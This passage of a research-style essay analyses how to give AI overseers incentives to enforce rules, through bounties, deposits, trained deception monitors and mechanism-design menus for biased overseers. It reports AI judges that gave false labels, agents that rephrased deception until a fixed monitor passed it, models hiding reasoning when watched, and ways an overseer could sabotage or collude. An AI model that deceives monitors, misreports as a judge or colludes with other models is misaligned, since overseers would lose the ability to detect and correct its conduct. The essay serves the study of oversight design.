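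However, more checking doesn't always reduce harm. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a firm that can respond to a sanction by redesigning its harmful conduct, so that the regulator has to detect it again. Below a certain level of investment, better AI monitoring can give the regulator more cases without changing the total harm, because the firm keeps redesigning. Above that level, the firm gives up once the regulator catches it. If the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper, the regulator has to invest more to reach that level. When people with limited time have to review what the AI flags, its false-alarm rate matters as much as how intensively it monitors.

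## How far an overseer's visible stake in enforcement can be relied on

In the inspection game, a larger reward for the overseer improves the actor's behaviour, while a harsher penalty for the actor leaves it unchanged. This suggests that outsiders could judge an overseer by its incentives, since a contract or a set of training rewards is much easier to read than a motive. If an overseer visibly gains from catching violations, or loses from missing them, perhaps people can expect it to enforce the rules.

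Economists have used this reasoning for fifty years, and it has considerable merit. It can also fail in several ways, some of which get worse as the reward grows.

### Paying enforcers enough to refuse a bribe

An enforcer who discovers a violation can report it or sell their silence. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, looked for ways to make silence unprofitable. One is to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, check on them, and dismiss anyone who takes a bribe. In a simplified version, honesty pays when:

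chance of discovery × value of the lost job > bribe

If the bribe is worth 10 and the chance of discovery is 20%, the job has to be worth at least 50 more than the enforcer's next best option. Alternatively, the enforcer can post a bond of that size and forfeit it if caught.

Becker and Stigler also proposed giving enforcers a share of what offenders pay. In the most radical version, private enforcers would keep the whole fine but pay the legal costs of anyone they accused unsuccessfully.

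Agarwal and colleagues apply this thinking to AI by choosing the actor's and the overseer's rewards together. Their basic game has no bribes, but one can be added to the payoffs used earlier. Once the overseer has found a violation, reporting it would lower the actor's payoff by 2 and raise the overseer's by 1, so any bribe between 1 and 2 leaves both better off. If the overseer's reward for a catch is 4, no such bribe exists. Doubling the actor's penalty to 4 would make it equal to that reward, and any higher penalty would make a bribe worthwhile again, so the reward has to rise along with the penalty. AI models don't usually pay each other, but two models that review each other's code could trade leniency.

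A larger reward also helps when nobody offers a bribe. In the equilibrium of the inspection game, the share of work that violates the rules is:

(false-alarm cost + audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

With a false-alarm cost of 0.5, an audit cost of 0.1 and a quarter of the work checked, this gives:

| Catch reward | Good behaviour | Uncaught violations | Rewards paid per 100 pieces of work |
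|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10 |
| 4 | 87% | 10% | 13 |
| 10 | 94% | 4% | 14 |

Raising the reward for each catch hardly increases the principal's total payout, because there are fewer catches. This is a strong case for generous rewards if the game describes the situation correctly.

### Deposits that overseers can lose

A stake can also be something the overseer stands to lose. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a protocol for AI agents that do work for people who have no reason to trust them. An agent puts down a deposit when it takes on a task. Anyone can challenge the result within a set period, and a verifier settles the dispute. If the challenge succeeds, the agent forfeits its deposit and the challenger earns a reward. The verifier also has a deposit at risk, because someone can appeal its ruling to a new verifier. The process continues until a result or ruling goes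 unchallenged for the set period.

The protocol depends on one condition:

deposit > cost of a challenge / estimated probability of an error

If a challenge costs 10 and one result in twenty is wrong, the deposit has to be above 200. If the agents improve until only one result in a thousand is wrong, it has to be above 10,000. The required deposit grows as the work gets better, which is another form of the verifier's dilemma. Shi and Joo suggest paying some challengers to investigate even when they don't expect a profit, which would help, but someone has to fund those payments.

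Their conclusion that honesty is then every participant's best choice doesn't follow. The condition makes it worthwhile to challenge a result, but it leaves out what an agent gains by cheating, which the agent would compare with its expected loss. The argument also uses one symbol both for the chance that a result is wrong and for the chance that a wrong result gets challenged. If the deposit is 250 and only 5% of wrong results get challenged, an agent that cheats loses 12.5 on average, so it will cheat if it gains 20 by doing so.

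The verifier's deposit has a different weakness. A verifier loses it when a later verifier disagrees, even if the first was right. If most verifiers share a mistake, the one that avoids it loses its deposit. Shi and Joo therefore ask for diverse verifiers, and they limit the protocol to tasks where an error can be demonstrated. Their paper, which comes from the company developing the protocol, describes a design and includes no experiment.

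It is also unclear whose stake this is, since a language model owns nothing and its operator would normally lose the deposit. That risk gives the operator a good reason to test its verifiers and replace bad ones, but the loss changes the model's behavior only if the operator retrains it in response.

### A monitor rewarded for well-grounded accusations

Training can give the overseer itself a reward. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained an agent and a monitor against each other, with a third model as a fixed verifier. The monitor reads everything the agent did and either reports that it found no deception or makes an accusation. An accusation has to quote the suspicious behaviour, quote the evidence and explain how one supports the other. The verifier then scores it:

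- +1 if the monitor correctly exposes a deception.
- 0 if it correctly reports that there is none.
- −1 if it makes an unsupported accusation or misses a deception.

The agent loses reward whenever the verifier upholds an accusation. Checking doesn't reduce the monitor's reward, so unlike the overseer in the inspection game, the monitor gains nothing by skipping checks.

In one set of tasks, the agent plays a professional who has a hidden aim or has made a mistake that nobody else knows about, and a user asks about it. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the agent's answers were deceptive, and its judgments matched people's on 93.3% of 480 samples. The table compares training for task reward alone with training under two monitors. The monitors have the same design and verifier, but only one of them learns.

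| Agent | Deception rate, task reward only | With a fixed monitor | With a trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 93% | 60% | 6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77% | 22% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 97% | 7% |

The largest agent became far more deceptive with the fixed monitor than with no monitor. Li and colleagues explain that an agent under a fixed monitor keeps trying new wordings until one gets through, and training then reinforces that wording. A monitor that learns can adapt to new wordings. Even a smaller monitor, Qwen2.5 3B, reduced the deception rate of Qwen3 8B to about 6%.

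The trained-monitor figures have wide margins of error, 17 to 19 percentage points, and the models are tiny by 2026 standards. But the difference between the two monitors is large for two of the three agents, and it comes from rewarding the monitor. This is the best direct evidence that a stake in enforcement can make an AI overseer better at its job.

### Who decides whether a catch is real

All these schemes need someone to verify the overseer's accusations. The principal can't reward true accusations without a way to tell them from false ones, and if it could easily check all the work itself, it might not need the overseer.

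A larger reward makes this harder. Suppose the judge who reviews accusations sometimes upholds one against acceptable work. In the inspection game, the overseer profits from accusing good work if the judge makes this mistake more often than:

(false-alarm cost + audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

The same expression gives the share of violations. With a catch reward of 1, the judge can wrongly uphold up to 40% of false accusations before the overseer does better by accusing everyone. With a reward of 4, the limit is 13%, and with 10 it is 6%. So a principal using bounties to reduce violations to 1% needs a judge that upholds fewer than 1% of false accusations. A larger penalty for false alarms gives the judge more room for error but discourages the overseer from checking. With a reward of 4 and a false-alarm penalty of 2, the limit and the share of violations both rise to 35%.

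Li and colleagues tested their verifier with parts removed. One part is a simple text search that rejects any accusation whose quotations don't appear in the record. Without it, the verifier upheld 51% of false accusations, and in a question-answering task the agent used a forbidden source of answers almost every time. When they instead removed the verifier's step-by-step reasoning, it rejected 87% of valid accusations, and the agent again used the forbidden source almost every time. The complete verifier upheld 2% of false accusations and rejected 9% of valid ones, and the agent's use of the forbidden source fell to zero.

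They also prove that training can tolerate some verifier error. Under their scoring, the limit is a one-in-four chance of misjudging an accusation, provided the penalties on the agent are large enough. The proof requires this limit to hold for every possible accusation, but the experiment measured average error rates. A monitor in training has a reason to look for accusations that the verifier gets wrong.

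The best reply to this objection is that confirming an accusation can be much easier than finding the fault. The overseer has to search a long record, but the judge only has to examine the passage the overseer cites, so a weaker or slower judge may be good enough. This works well for a quoted lie or a line of code that crashes, but less well for an omission or for research where experts disagree about what counts as an error. It also doesn't help much with misses, because to penalise an overseer that wrongly reports "no deception", the judge has to find the deception on its own.

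An overseer that chooses what the judge sees can do damage even when the judge is fairly accurate. Agarwal and colleagues show that their scheme of random reviews deters violations only if it punishes bad work sufficiently more often than good work. Suppose the judge reviews every flagged answer and 5% of the rest, and condemns 90% of the bad answers it sees and 5% of the good ones. An overseer trying to sabotage the system could flag every good answer and no bad ones. The judge would then condemn 4.5% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, so the actor would do slightly better by misbehaving.

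### A bounty depends on violations continuing

It may be impossible to get intensive monitoring from enforcers paid for each violation they catch, because they foresee that strong deterrence will reduce their revenue. The economist Mitchell Polinsky made this point in 1980, and *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* develops it. *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a response to Becker and Stigler, argues more generally that private enforcement is clearly better than public enforcement in fewer areas than they believed.

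This objection assumes that the overseer plans ahead and can affect how many violations occur. If training scores each verdict separately, the overseer gains nothing from letting one violation pass in order to have more to catch later. The objection is stronger for an overseer that has a memory, a long-running job and some contact with the actor, or that plans ahead for reasons its developer didn't intend.

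A larger reward for the overseer can even increase violations. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2004 paper on this result, Luciano Andreozzi's *Rewarding policemen increases crime*. The result depends on the order of moves. In the ordinary inspection game, neither side knows what the other will do. If the overseer moves first, it sets a rate of checking, and the actor sees that rate before deciding how to behave.

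The payoffs used earlier can illustrate this, with one addition: the overseer now loses 1 for every violation it misses. As before, the actor behaves well if the overseer checks at least 25% of the work, and violates the rules if it checks less. The overseer has two sensible options:

- **Deter.** It checks 25% of the work, and the actor behaves. Each check costs 0.6 and finds nothing, so the overseer loses 0.15 on average.
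- **Tolerate.** It checks slightly less than 25%, and the actor always violates. With a catch reward of 1, the overseer gets 0.25 × 0.9 − 0.75 × 1, which is a loss of about 0.53.

The overseer therefore checks enough to deter all violations. If the catch reward rises to 4, tolerating violations earns the overseer 0.25 × 3.9 − 0.75, or about 0.23, so it deliberately checks too little to deter them, and every piece of work is a violation. If the overseer and the system it oversees chose at the same time, the same increase would raise good behaviour from 76% to 89%.

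An AI overseer is effectively the first mover if its developer freezes and deploys it while the actor keeps learning, or if the actor can probe it to learn how often it checks. Whether it would exploit this depends, again, on whether anything in its training rewards the total number of violations it catches over time. The principal can defend against this by setting the rate of checking instead of leaving it to the overseer, or by increasing the penalty for misses. In this example, the overseer goes back to deterring violations if the penalty for each miss is more than 1.5, but the principal can penalise only the misses it finds.

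### Bounties compared with payments withdrawn after a miss

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model this choice for a market in which 50 private auditors check 50 AI companies. The auditors are organisations, but the same incentives would apply to AI overseers. A high-quality auditor detects an unsafe company 60% of the time and a low-quality one never does, but the government can't tell them apart. Quality costs money, so without a subsidy a high-quality auditor loses 1 while a low-quality one breaks even.

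Companies see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only if they face a high-quality auditor. The government can offer one of two payments, each worth 1.2:

- A bounty goes to an auditor for catching an unsafe company.
- A "vigilant" payment goes to every auditor, but the government takes it back if an unsafe company got past them.

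These are the auditor's profits:

| Companies are | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The outcome depends on the companies in the last row. A good auditor makes them behave, so it finds nothing and never earns a bounty. It would have earned more by staying bad. Under the vigilant payment, the good auditor keeps its money because nothing went wrong, while the bad one loses it.

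Bova and colleagues then simulated auditors and companies that copy whoever is doing well. With bounties, auditors stopped investing in quality and companies behaved as if there were no auditors. With vigilant payments, many auditors became high-quality where it mattered most, and companies became safer. The table makes the bounty look worse than it has to, since 1.2 doesn't cover a good auditor's costs even when every company is unsafe. But a larger bounty wouldn't change the last row, where nobody can earn it. The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), also reports that mixing the two payments only weakens the vigilant one.

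The vigilant payment isn't a complete solution either. As the first row shows, once all companies are safe whatever the auditor does, an auditor can stop investing and still receive 1.2. Quality then declines until unsafe behaviour returns, which is why not every auditor in the simulation ended up high-quality. The model also assumes that companies can observe how good an auditor is. If they couldn't, good auditors would catch some unsafe companies, and bounties would look better.

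Above all, the government has to learn about the violations that auditors missed. Bova and colleagues say it needs its own capacity to monitor AI incidents. For an AI overseer, random review can supply some of this information. If a judge examines a random 5% of 10,000 answers that the overseer didn't flag and finds three violations, there are probably around 60 in total, though three cases give only a rough estimate. The payment would never be withdrawn for violations that people recognise only much later or never.

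### Stakes that outsiders can't see

An overseer's visible stake in enforcement may be smaller than a hidden stake in leniency. Environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, had a professional duty to report pollution accurately, but the plants they audited chose and paid them. An auditor known for strict readings could expect to lose business.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator over two years. The experiment covered 473 plants, which the researchers divided at random into two groups. Plants in one group went on hiring their own auditors. In the other group:

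- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent staff returned to some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported many plants as just below the legal limit when their true emissions were higher. For particulate matter, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

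This field experiment, with real money and real pollution, supports the central claim that incentives can make overseers honest and that honest overseers change the behaviour of those they oversee. It is weaker evidence for bounties, because most of the reform consisted of removing the hidden stake, and the payment added in the second year rewarded accuracy whether or not the reading showed a violation. The regulator could also find the true reading by measuring again. The reforms were introduced together, so the overall result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

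In Gujarat, anyone could discover the conflict of interest by asking who paid the auditor, but an AI overseer's competing motive may not appear in any contract. The Claude judges that Lynch and colleagues studied had no financial connection with the model they judged, yet several gave false labels when a true one would have helped train future models not to refuse. Someone who read only the judges' instructions would have seen no reason for this.

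Becker and Stigler would raise the visible reward until it outweighs the hidden motive. This works for bribes because the most an offender will pay is roughly what they would lose if punished. There is no similar limit on how much weight a model might give to the consequences of its verdict. Removing the hidden stake, as the Gujarat reform did, is more promising. For an AI overseer, that could mean withholding information about what follows from its verdicts, or preventing it from affecting what follows.

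### What a reward in training leaves behind

An employee who takes a bribe risks losing next month's salary, but an overseer that has finished training has no future rewards to lose. Its past rewards affect its behavior only through the habits they produced.

Those habits may differ from the ones the developer intended. A monitor rewarded for well-grounded accusations may have learned to look for deception. It may instead have learned to write accusations that its verifier accepts, or to be thorough when it appears to be under evaluation. All three habits would have earned about the same reward during training, so people couldn't tell from the list of rewards which one the monitor had learned.

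One answer is that the developer can rely on the monitor's behavior without knowing what it wants. The monitor in the experiment by Li and colleagues made agents more honest, whatever its reasons. This answer is reasonable while the monitor's work resembles its training, but it gives little reassurance about a monitor that behaves well because it expects someone to check. Another answer is to maintain the overseer's stake during deployment by reviewing a random sample of its verdicts and training it further on the results, although this training could also teach it to satisfy the reviewer.

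Telling an overseer in its prompt that it will earn a reward for each problem it catches is weaker than either, because this gives the model a stake only if it already cares about the reward.

### Hurwicz on guarding the guardians

Each of these schemes relies on someone further up: the judge who confirms catches, the staff who repeat the measurements, or the government that discovers the misses. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) opens with two old views of this problem. The Roman poet Juvenal thought it pointless to post guards over an untrustworthy wife, because the guards would be untrustworthy too. Plato thought a city should be able to trust its guardians, and that it was absurd to suppose they needed oversight.

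Hurwicz himself treated guardians as players. Speaking to Twin Cities Business, he contrasted a game in which people make only legal moves with the "true game", in which they also make illegal ones. Whoever writes the rules has to assume that "the players will try to cheat". A guard who accepts a bribe is making an illegal move in the true game, so good rules have to give guards, like everyone else, a reason to do their job.

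Adding a guard to watch another guard helps only if the new one also has a reason to do its job, and the same goes for each guard added above it. But only one of them has to be honest, and all the guards below it can be corruptible. If a third-level reviewer is honest and can spot failures at the second level, the second-level guard has a reason to do its job properly, which gives the first-level guard a reason too.

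For AI overseers, this role probably falls to a few people who review randomly chosen verdicts. They have to be honest and also able to recognise a bad verdict. If the work is too difficult for them to judge, even good incentives for the overseers below them can't be relied on.

### What a visible stake is evidence of

Suppose an overseer has found a violation. Leaving aside smaller costs, it does better to report it when:

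(chance the judge upholds the report × reward) + (chance that silence is discovered × penalty) > hidden gain from silence

Outsiders can see an overseer's reward for a true report and its penalty for a miss. With some work, they can also measure how often the judge upholds true reports and how often random review exposes misses. If the reward is 4 and the judge upholds 90% of true reports, while the penalty is 10 and random review exposes 5% of misses, then reporting a violation is worth 4.1 more to the overseer than missing it (0.9 × 4 + 0.05 × 10). Outsiders can therefore calculate how strong a hidden motive to stay silent would have to be to outweigh the visible stake, but they can't tell from these figures whether the overseer has such a motive.

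An overseer that loses something by staying silent deserves more confidence than one that loses nothing, particularly against ordinary temptations such as saving effort or pleasing a customer. An overseer whose stake favours lax enforcement, as it did in Gujarat, deserves suspicion. For a trained model, even this limited conclusion needs evidence that the reward changed its behaviour and that the change lasts outside training.

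A visible stake is no evidence that the overseer can find violations. An incapable overseer with a large bounty will miss the same faults as one with no bounty, and may make more false accusations. If the stake rewards only catches, it doesn't even show that the overseer would prefer fewer violations.

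## Limiting what a biased overseer can decide

A principal that can't rule out a hidden motive in its overseer can still choose how much the overseer gets to decide. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary and purely theoretical paper, analyses this choice for an overseer that is biased and weaker than the actor. It compares an overseer that can only approve or reject the actor with one that can restrict the actor's options and one that can set the actor's rewards. Although the overseer knows something useful that the principal doesn't, giving it more power to act on that knowledge can leave the principal worse off.

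### An actor and an overseer with different biases

Suppose an AI agent buys euros for a company every week. The right amount depends on which bills are due and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million. The agent can see the bills but tends to buy 0.3 million too many. The overseer can't see the bills, but it can detect the agent's bias. The overseer is itself biased toward buying 0.1 million too many.

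In the model, the right action is a number θ between 0 and 1. The actor sees θ and prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The overseer sees b but not θ, and prefers θ + w, where w is its own bias. The principal sees neither θ nor b, and wants the action to equal θ. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the one it prefers, so an action 0.3 above θ gives the principal a loss of 0.09.

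The principal could also do without the actor and always buy 0.5, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. An actor with a bias of more than about 0.29 in either direction does worse.

### Three amounts of power

**Approving or rejecting the actor.** If the overseer approves, the actor chooses θ + b and the principal loses b². If it rejects, the action is fixed at 0.5 and the principal loses 1/12. The overseer decides by comparing its own losses, so it approves when:

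(b − w)² ≤ 1/12 + w²

An overseer with a bias of w = 0.1 approves any actor with a bias between about −0.21 and 0.41. The principal would want it to approve only actors with a bias between −0.29 and 0.29. The overseer is therefore too lenient with actors that lean the same way as it does and too strict with those that lean the other way. It judges the actor before either of them knows what the task will require, whereas Claude Code's auto mode approves or rejects individual commands.

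**Setting the permitted actions.** If the actor prefers higher actions than the overseer does, the overseer's best choice is a cap at 1 + 2w − b. If the actor prefers lower ones, it is a floor at 2w − b. When their biases differ by half a unit or more, the overseer does best to permit only a single action, w + 0.5. Writing d for b − w, the principal's loss is:

d² − (4/3)|d|³ + 2wd(1 − 2|d|) + w² when |d| is below 0.5, and 1/12 + w² otherwise

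For an actor with a bias of 0.3, an overseer with w = 0.1 sets the cap at 0.9, whereas the principal would have set it at 0.7. The overseer even restricts an unbiased actor, setting a floor of 0.2, because that actor buys less than the overseer would like.

**Setting the actor's rewards.** The overseer can add a reward of −2(b − w)a to the actor's payoff, where a is the action. When b is larger than w, this works like a tax on every euro bought. The actor now maximises:

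−(a − θ − b)² − 2(b − w)a

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = θ + w, which is the action the overseer wants. The principal loses w² whatever the actor's bias. The nearest equivalent in practice is an AI judge whose scores are used to train another model.

More power never hurts the overseer, because it can always copy what it would have done with less. An overseer that chooses which actions to permit can approve the actor by permitting every action, or reject it by permitting only 0.5. An overseer that sets rewards can permit a set of actions by giving 0 for those actions and minus infinity for the rest. If the overseer's bias w is zero, it has the same losses as the principal, so more power never hurts the principal either. Otherwise, the overseer uses its extra options to move the action towards θ + w, which may bring the action closer to θ or take it further away.

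### When more power helps the principal

Suppose that w is 0.1 and that the actor has a bias of 0.3 with probability p and no bias otherwise. These are the principal's losses with each kind of actor:

| Overseer's power | Actor with no bias | Actor with a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Set permitted actions | 0.0027 | 0.0633 |
| Set rewards | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

More power does more to correct a biased actor and more to spoil an unbiased one. Which effect matters more depends on how common biased actors are:

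| Overseer's power | p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | **0.0045** | 0.0090 | 0.0270 |
| Set permitted actions | 0.0057 | **0.0087** | 0.0209 |
| Set rewards | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | **0.0100** |

Approval is best for the principal when p is below about 0.09, permission-setting is best when p is between about 0.09 and 0.12, and reward-setting is best above that. The overseer always prefers more power. At p = 0.05, the overseer's loss falls from 0.0115 with approval to 0.0097 with permission-setting and zero with reward-setting, while the principal's loss more than doubles.

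The overseer's bias has the opposite effect. If p stays at 0.05, the principal does best with reward-setting when w is below about 0.06, permission-setting when w is between about 0.06 and 0.08, and approval when w is higher.

Approval is less useful here than the table suggests, because this overseer approves both kinds of actor and the principal would get the same result without it. The principal would prefer the overseer to reject the biased actor, since always buying 0.5 gives a loss of 0.083, compared with 0.09 from the biased actor.

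The principal could also set a single cap for every actor itself, which requires no knowledge of the individual actor. Bergemann and colleagues show that the best such cap, under conditions this example meets, is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, or about 0.93 at p = 0.05. With its own cap, the principal's losses in the example would be 0.0034, 0.0066 and 0.0186 at the three values of p. At p = 0.05 and p = 0.10, these losses are smaller than those from any of the three uses of the overseer. Using the overseer is better only when p is above about 0.15 and the overseer sets the rewards. The overseer is therefore worth using only if its knowledge of the actor helps the principal more than its bias hurts.

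### A menu that makes misreporting costly

To choose between these options, the principal has to know w and p at least roughly. Bergemann and colleagues propose a scheme that requires knowing only an upper limit on the size of the overseer's bias. The principal writes a menu of reward schedules in advance, one for each bias the actor might have, and the overseer can only pick one of them. Picking a schedule amounts to reporting a value r for the actor's bias.

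For an action a between 0 and 1, the schedule pays −2ra, where r is the reported bias. An actor with bias b then behaves as if its bias were b − r. If the report is true, this difference is zero and the actor chooses θ, which is what the principal wants.

This linear part isn't enough on its own, because the overseer would misreport. If an actor's bias is 0.3, an overseer with w = 0.1 would report 0.2. That would leave the actor with a bias of 0.1, just as if the overseer had set the rewards freely.

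Each schedule therefore also permits two extreme actions, one far above the normal range and one equally far below it. If the high one is A, the low one is 1 − A. The schedule forbids everything else, and pays:

- (A − 1)² − 2Ar for the high extreme
- (A − 1)² − 2(1 − A)r for the low extreme

With these payments, the actor prefers A to 1 exactly when its remaining target, θ + b − r, is above 1, and prefers 1 − A to 0 exactly when that target is below 0. After a true report, the target is θ, which is always within the normal range, so the actor has no reason to take an extreme action. If the overseer understates the bias, the actor takes the high extreme action whenever θ is large enough, and if the overseer overstates it, the actor takes the low one whenever θ is small enough.

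Suppose A is 1.8, so the extremes are buying 1.8 million euros or selling 0.8 million. The overseer reports a bias of 0.2 when its true bias is 0.3. Whenever θ is below 0.9, it gets exactly the purchase it wants. In the other 10% of cases, the agent buys 1.8 million. The overseer's average loss is 0.056, compared with 0.010 for an honest report. Even understating the bias by 0.01 would raise its loss to 0.013.

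Honesty is the overseer's only best choice for any bias up to a limit W, in either direction, provided that:

A > 1 + W + √(W² + 2W)

With W = 0.1, A has to be above 1.56. The overseer's information still reaches the actor, but the overseer has no useful discretion left. In theory, the principal's loss falls to zero.

This result assumes that the overseer can read the actor's bias accurately and that rewards shift the actor by a predictable amount. For present systems, these are its least plausible assumptions, though those about the overseer's own bias are also doubtful. The commitment it requires is easier to arrange, at least in training.

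### If the overseer misreads the actor

In the model, the overseer learns b exactly and without effort, and the actor can't affect what it sees. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the overseer might learn b by reading the actor's written reasoning. But Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that models can be selective about what they write when they suspect someone is watching. An actor's bias is also unlikely to be a single number that stays the same from one task to the next.

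The menu is very sensitive to honest mistakes, because they trigger the same extreme actions as lies. Suppose the menu has a schedule for every possible bias, A is 1.8, and the overseer reports what it sees but is off by 0.05 in one direction or the other. The principal's average loss is then about 0.036. If the overseer made the same mistakes while setting the rewards freely, with w = 0.1, the average loss would be only about 0.0125. The menu is the better choice only when the typical mistake is smaller than about 0.015. An overseer that knew it might be wrong could choose whichever report protected it best, but then the proof of honesty would no longer apply.

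This also increases the loss from being cautious about the overseer's bias. A principal with little idea of how biased its overseer is might set the limit W at 1, which requires A to be above 3.73. With A at 3.8, the principal loses about 0.40 on average from a misreading of 0.05, nearly five times what it would lose by always buying 0.5.

When the overseer is slightly wrong, capping the actor's purchases does much less damage than the scheme that is best in theory, because a cap that is a little too high or low changes the purchase only a little. A principal with an inaccurate overseer may therefore do better with the cruder cap.

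### If the overseer's bias takes another form

The menu works only if the overseer's bias is limited and the overseer wants an action near θ and dislikes large errors, because the extreme actions deter it from lying. The menu pays the actor, so an overseer that doesn't care about the purchases has no reason to report accurately, or even to look.

An overseer whose goal was to make the principal fail could use the menu to increase the principal's loss. Suppose the actor's bias is 0.3, A is 1.8, and the overseer reports a bias of zero. The agent would buy 1.8 million euros in 30% of weeks, and the principal's average loss would be about 0.34, compared with 0.09 without oversight. The principal would have created this danger by permitting the extreme actions.

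Less hostile overseers may not fit the model either. If someone had tested the Claude judges from the experiment by Lynch and colleagues only on labels whose consequences the judges didn't object to, they could have concluded that the judges' bias was small and set the limit too low. An overseer that wants to protect the actor from shutdown differs from the model in another way, because it cares what happens to the actor, while the overseer in the model cares only about the action.

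A principal can still measure an overseer's errors on ordinary work and use them to set a limit on what it can decide. This is most reasonable when the bias is consistent, such as a habit of approving slightly too much, and least reasonable when the overseer has a motive that affects its decisions only in rare situations.

### If rewards don't steer the actor as intended

Bergemann and colleagues add the reward to the actor's existing objective, so the principal must know how much weight the actor gives that objective. If the actor gives its own target twice the weight the principal assumed, a reward designed to cancel a bias of 0.3 will cancel only half of it.

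An AI system's "preferences" might mean several things. Taken literally, they are whatever training has reinforced. The word can also be shorthand for stable choices, in which case nothing inside the model has to resemble a wish. This second reading assumes less, but it still requires choices consistent enough to predict. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that researchers disagree about how coherent AI systems' goals are.

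Training also changes the model's preferences instead of just adding a reward to them. In his Hinton Lectures, Christiano argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. In the euro example, the agent might find a way to make a large purchase look like a small one. The formula would still correctly describe the recorded purchases, but the real ones would drift away from θ.

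The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), blames much recent misbehaviour on training that optimises imperfect measures, such as user approval or the share of tasks completed. He recommends narrower systems with carefully calibrated measures. The model fits such systems best because it requires an action that the principal can measure on a scale, such as buying currency, rather than one like writing a safety assessment.

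Permissions depend less on what the agent wants. If the company's bank refuses any purchase above 900,000 euros, the cap holds however the agent responds to rewards, unless it finds a way around the bank's controls. The comparison of losses leaves out this advantage of setting permissions. But a list of forbidden actions covers only what the principal has thought of. The UK AI Security Institute, whose Alignment Project funded the paper, asks in its research agenda how well proposed safety mechanisms would hold up against actions that nobody anticipated. The menu is vulnerable to such actions because it relies on the principal being able to forbid everything outside the normal range except the two extremes.

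### If the principal won't carry out the threat

The extreme actions deter the overseer only if the principal would let them happen. Suppose the overseer has misreported and the agent is about to buy 1.8 million euros. The company would want to stop the purchase, and if the overseer expects it to step in, the overseer can go back to reporting 0.2.

In one respect, a principal can commit more easily to an AI system than to an employee, because it can write the reward schedule into software that runs without further approval. The best place to do this is in training, where an extreme action can be simulated without harming the company. However, this requires the overseer to care about simulated purchases as much as real ones, or to learn habits that carry over to deployment. In deployment itself, few companies would knowingly permit an agent to take a disastrous action to keep its overseer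 honest.

Some forms of oversight work without such a commitment. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, study a principal that tests an AI system before relying on it. They find that, without commitment, testing helps only if the system has imperfect recall, meaning that it can't tell a test from the real task. The principal then doesn't need to threaten anything it would later regret.

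### Responses to the paper

Public discussion has mostly been about the broader idea of controlling AI systems through incentives, which economists call mechanism design. The paper also proposes ways to do this, by scoring AI agents against each other's reports and by linking their rewards. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents* (2026) summarises an article in which Helen Qu, a research fellow at the Flatiron Institute, questions the assumption that AI models will respond to incentives. Stephen Morris, one of the paper's three economists, replies that AI systems aren't rational and are "just algorithms at work", but that treating them as rational may still help people predict and control them.

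Morris's reply is a fair defence of the method, and it turns the question into one that experiments can test. A rough prediction of the actor's behaviour may be enough for approval and permissions, but the menu needs a much more exact one, since small departures from the predicted behaviour can lead to extreme actions. Qu sees mechanism design as one layer of protection alongside regulation, training and the study of models' internal workings. The article also leaves open whether a mechanism designed for one task would work for another.

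The economist Lynne Kiesling, who writes the blog Knowledge Problem, calls the paper an excellent foundation but objects that its model is static. The principal starts with fixed beliefs and designs the rules once, and the model doesn't specify who may change the rules when circumstances change. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and name dynamic versions of the model as future work.

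Kiesling's alternative comes from electricity markets in which household devices bid for power every few minutes. When demand approaches the network's capacity, the price rises and the devices use less. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households, those on real-time prices cut peak demand by 15 to 17%. This shows that a system can keep correcting itself without anyone knowing what each device's owner wants.

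The comparison works only where someone can measure the error. A network operator can compare demand with capacity at any moment, but the principal in the model never sees θ. The company buying euros would find out later how many it had needed, so it could revise its estimate of both biases every few weeks. An organisation that relies on AI systems for safety research might not find out for years. A reader of Kiesling's post adds that a market that adjusts every five minutes would be too slow to stop an agent from taking an irreversible action.

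Her proposal also conflicts with the menu. A principal that can rewrite the rules when they work badly is better protected against its own mistakes, but the overseer then has reason to expect the principal to remove the extreme actions as soon as they start to cost money.

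## Scoring overseers against one another

A bounty works only if a judge can confirm each problem an overseer reports. When nobody can, a principal can still give the same work to two overseers and score each one's report against the other's.

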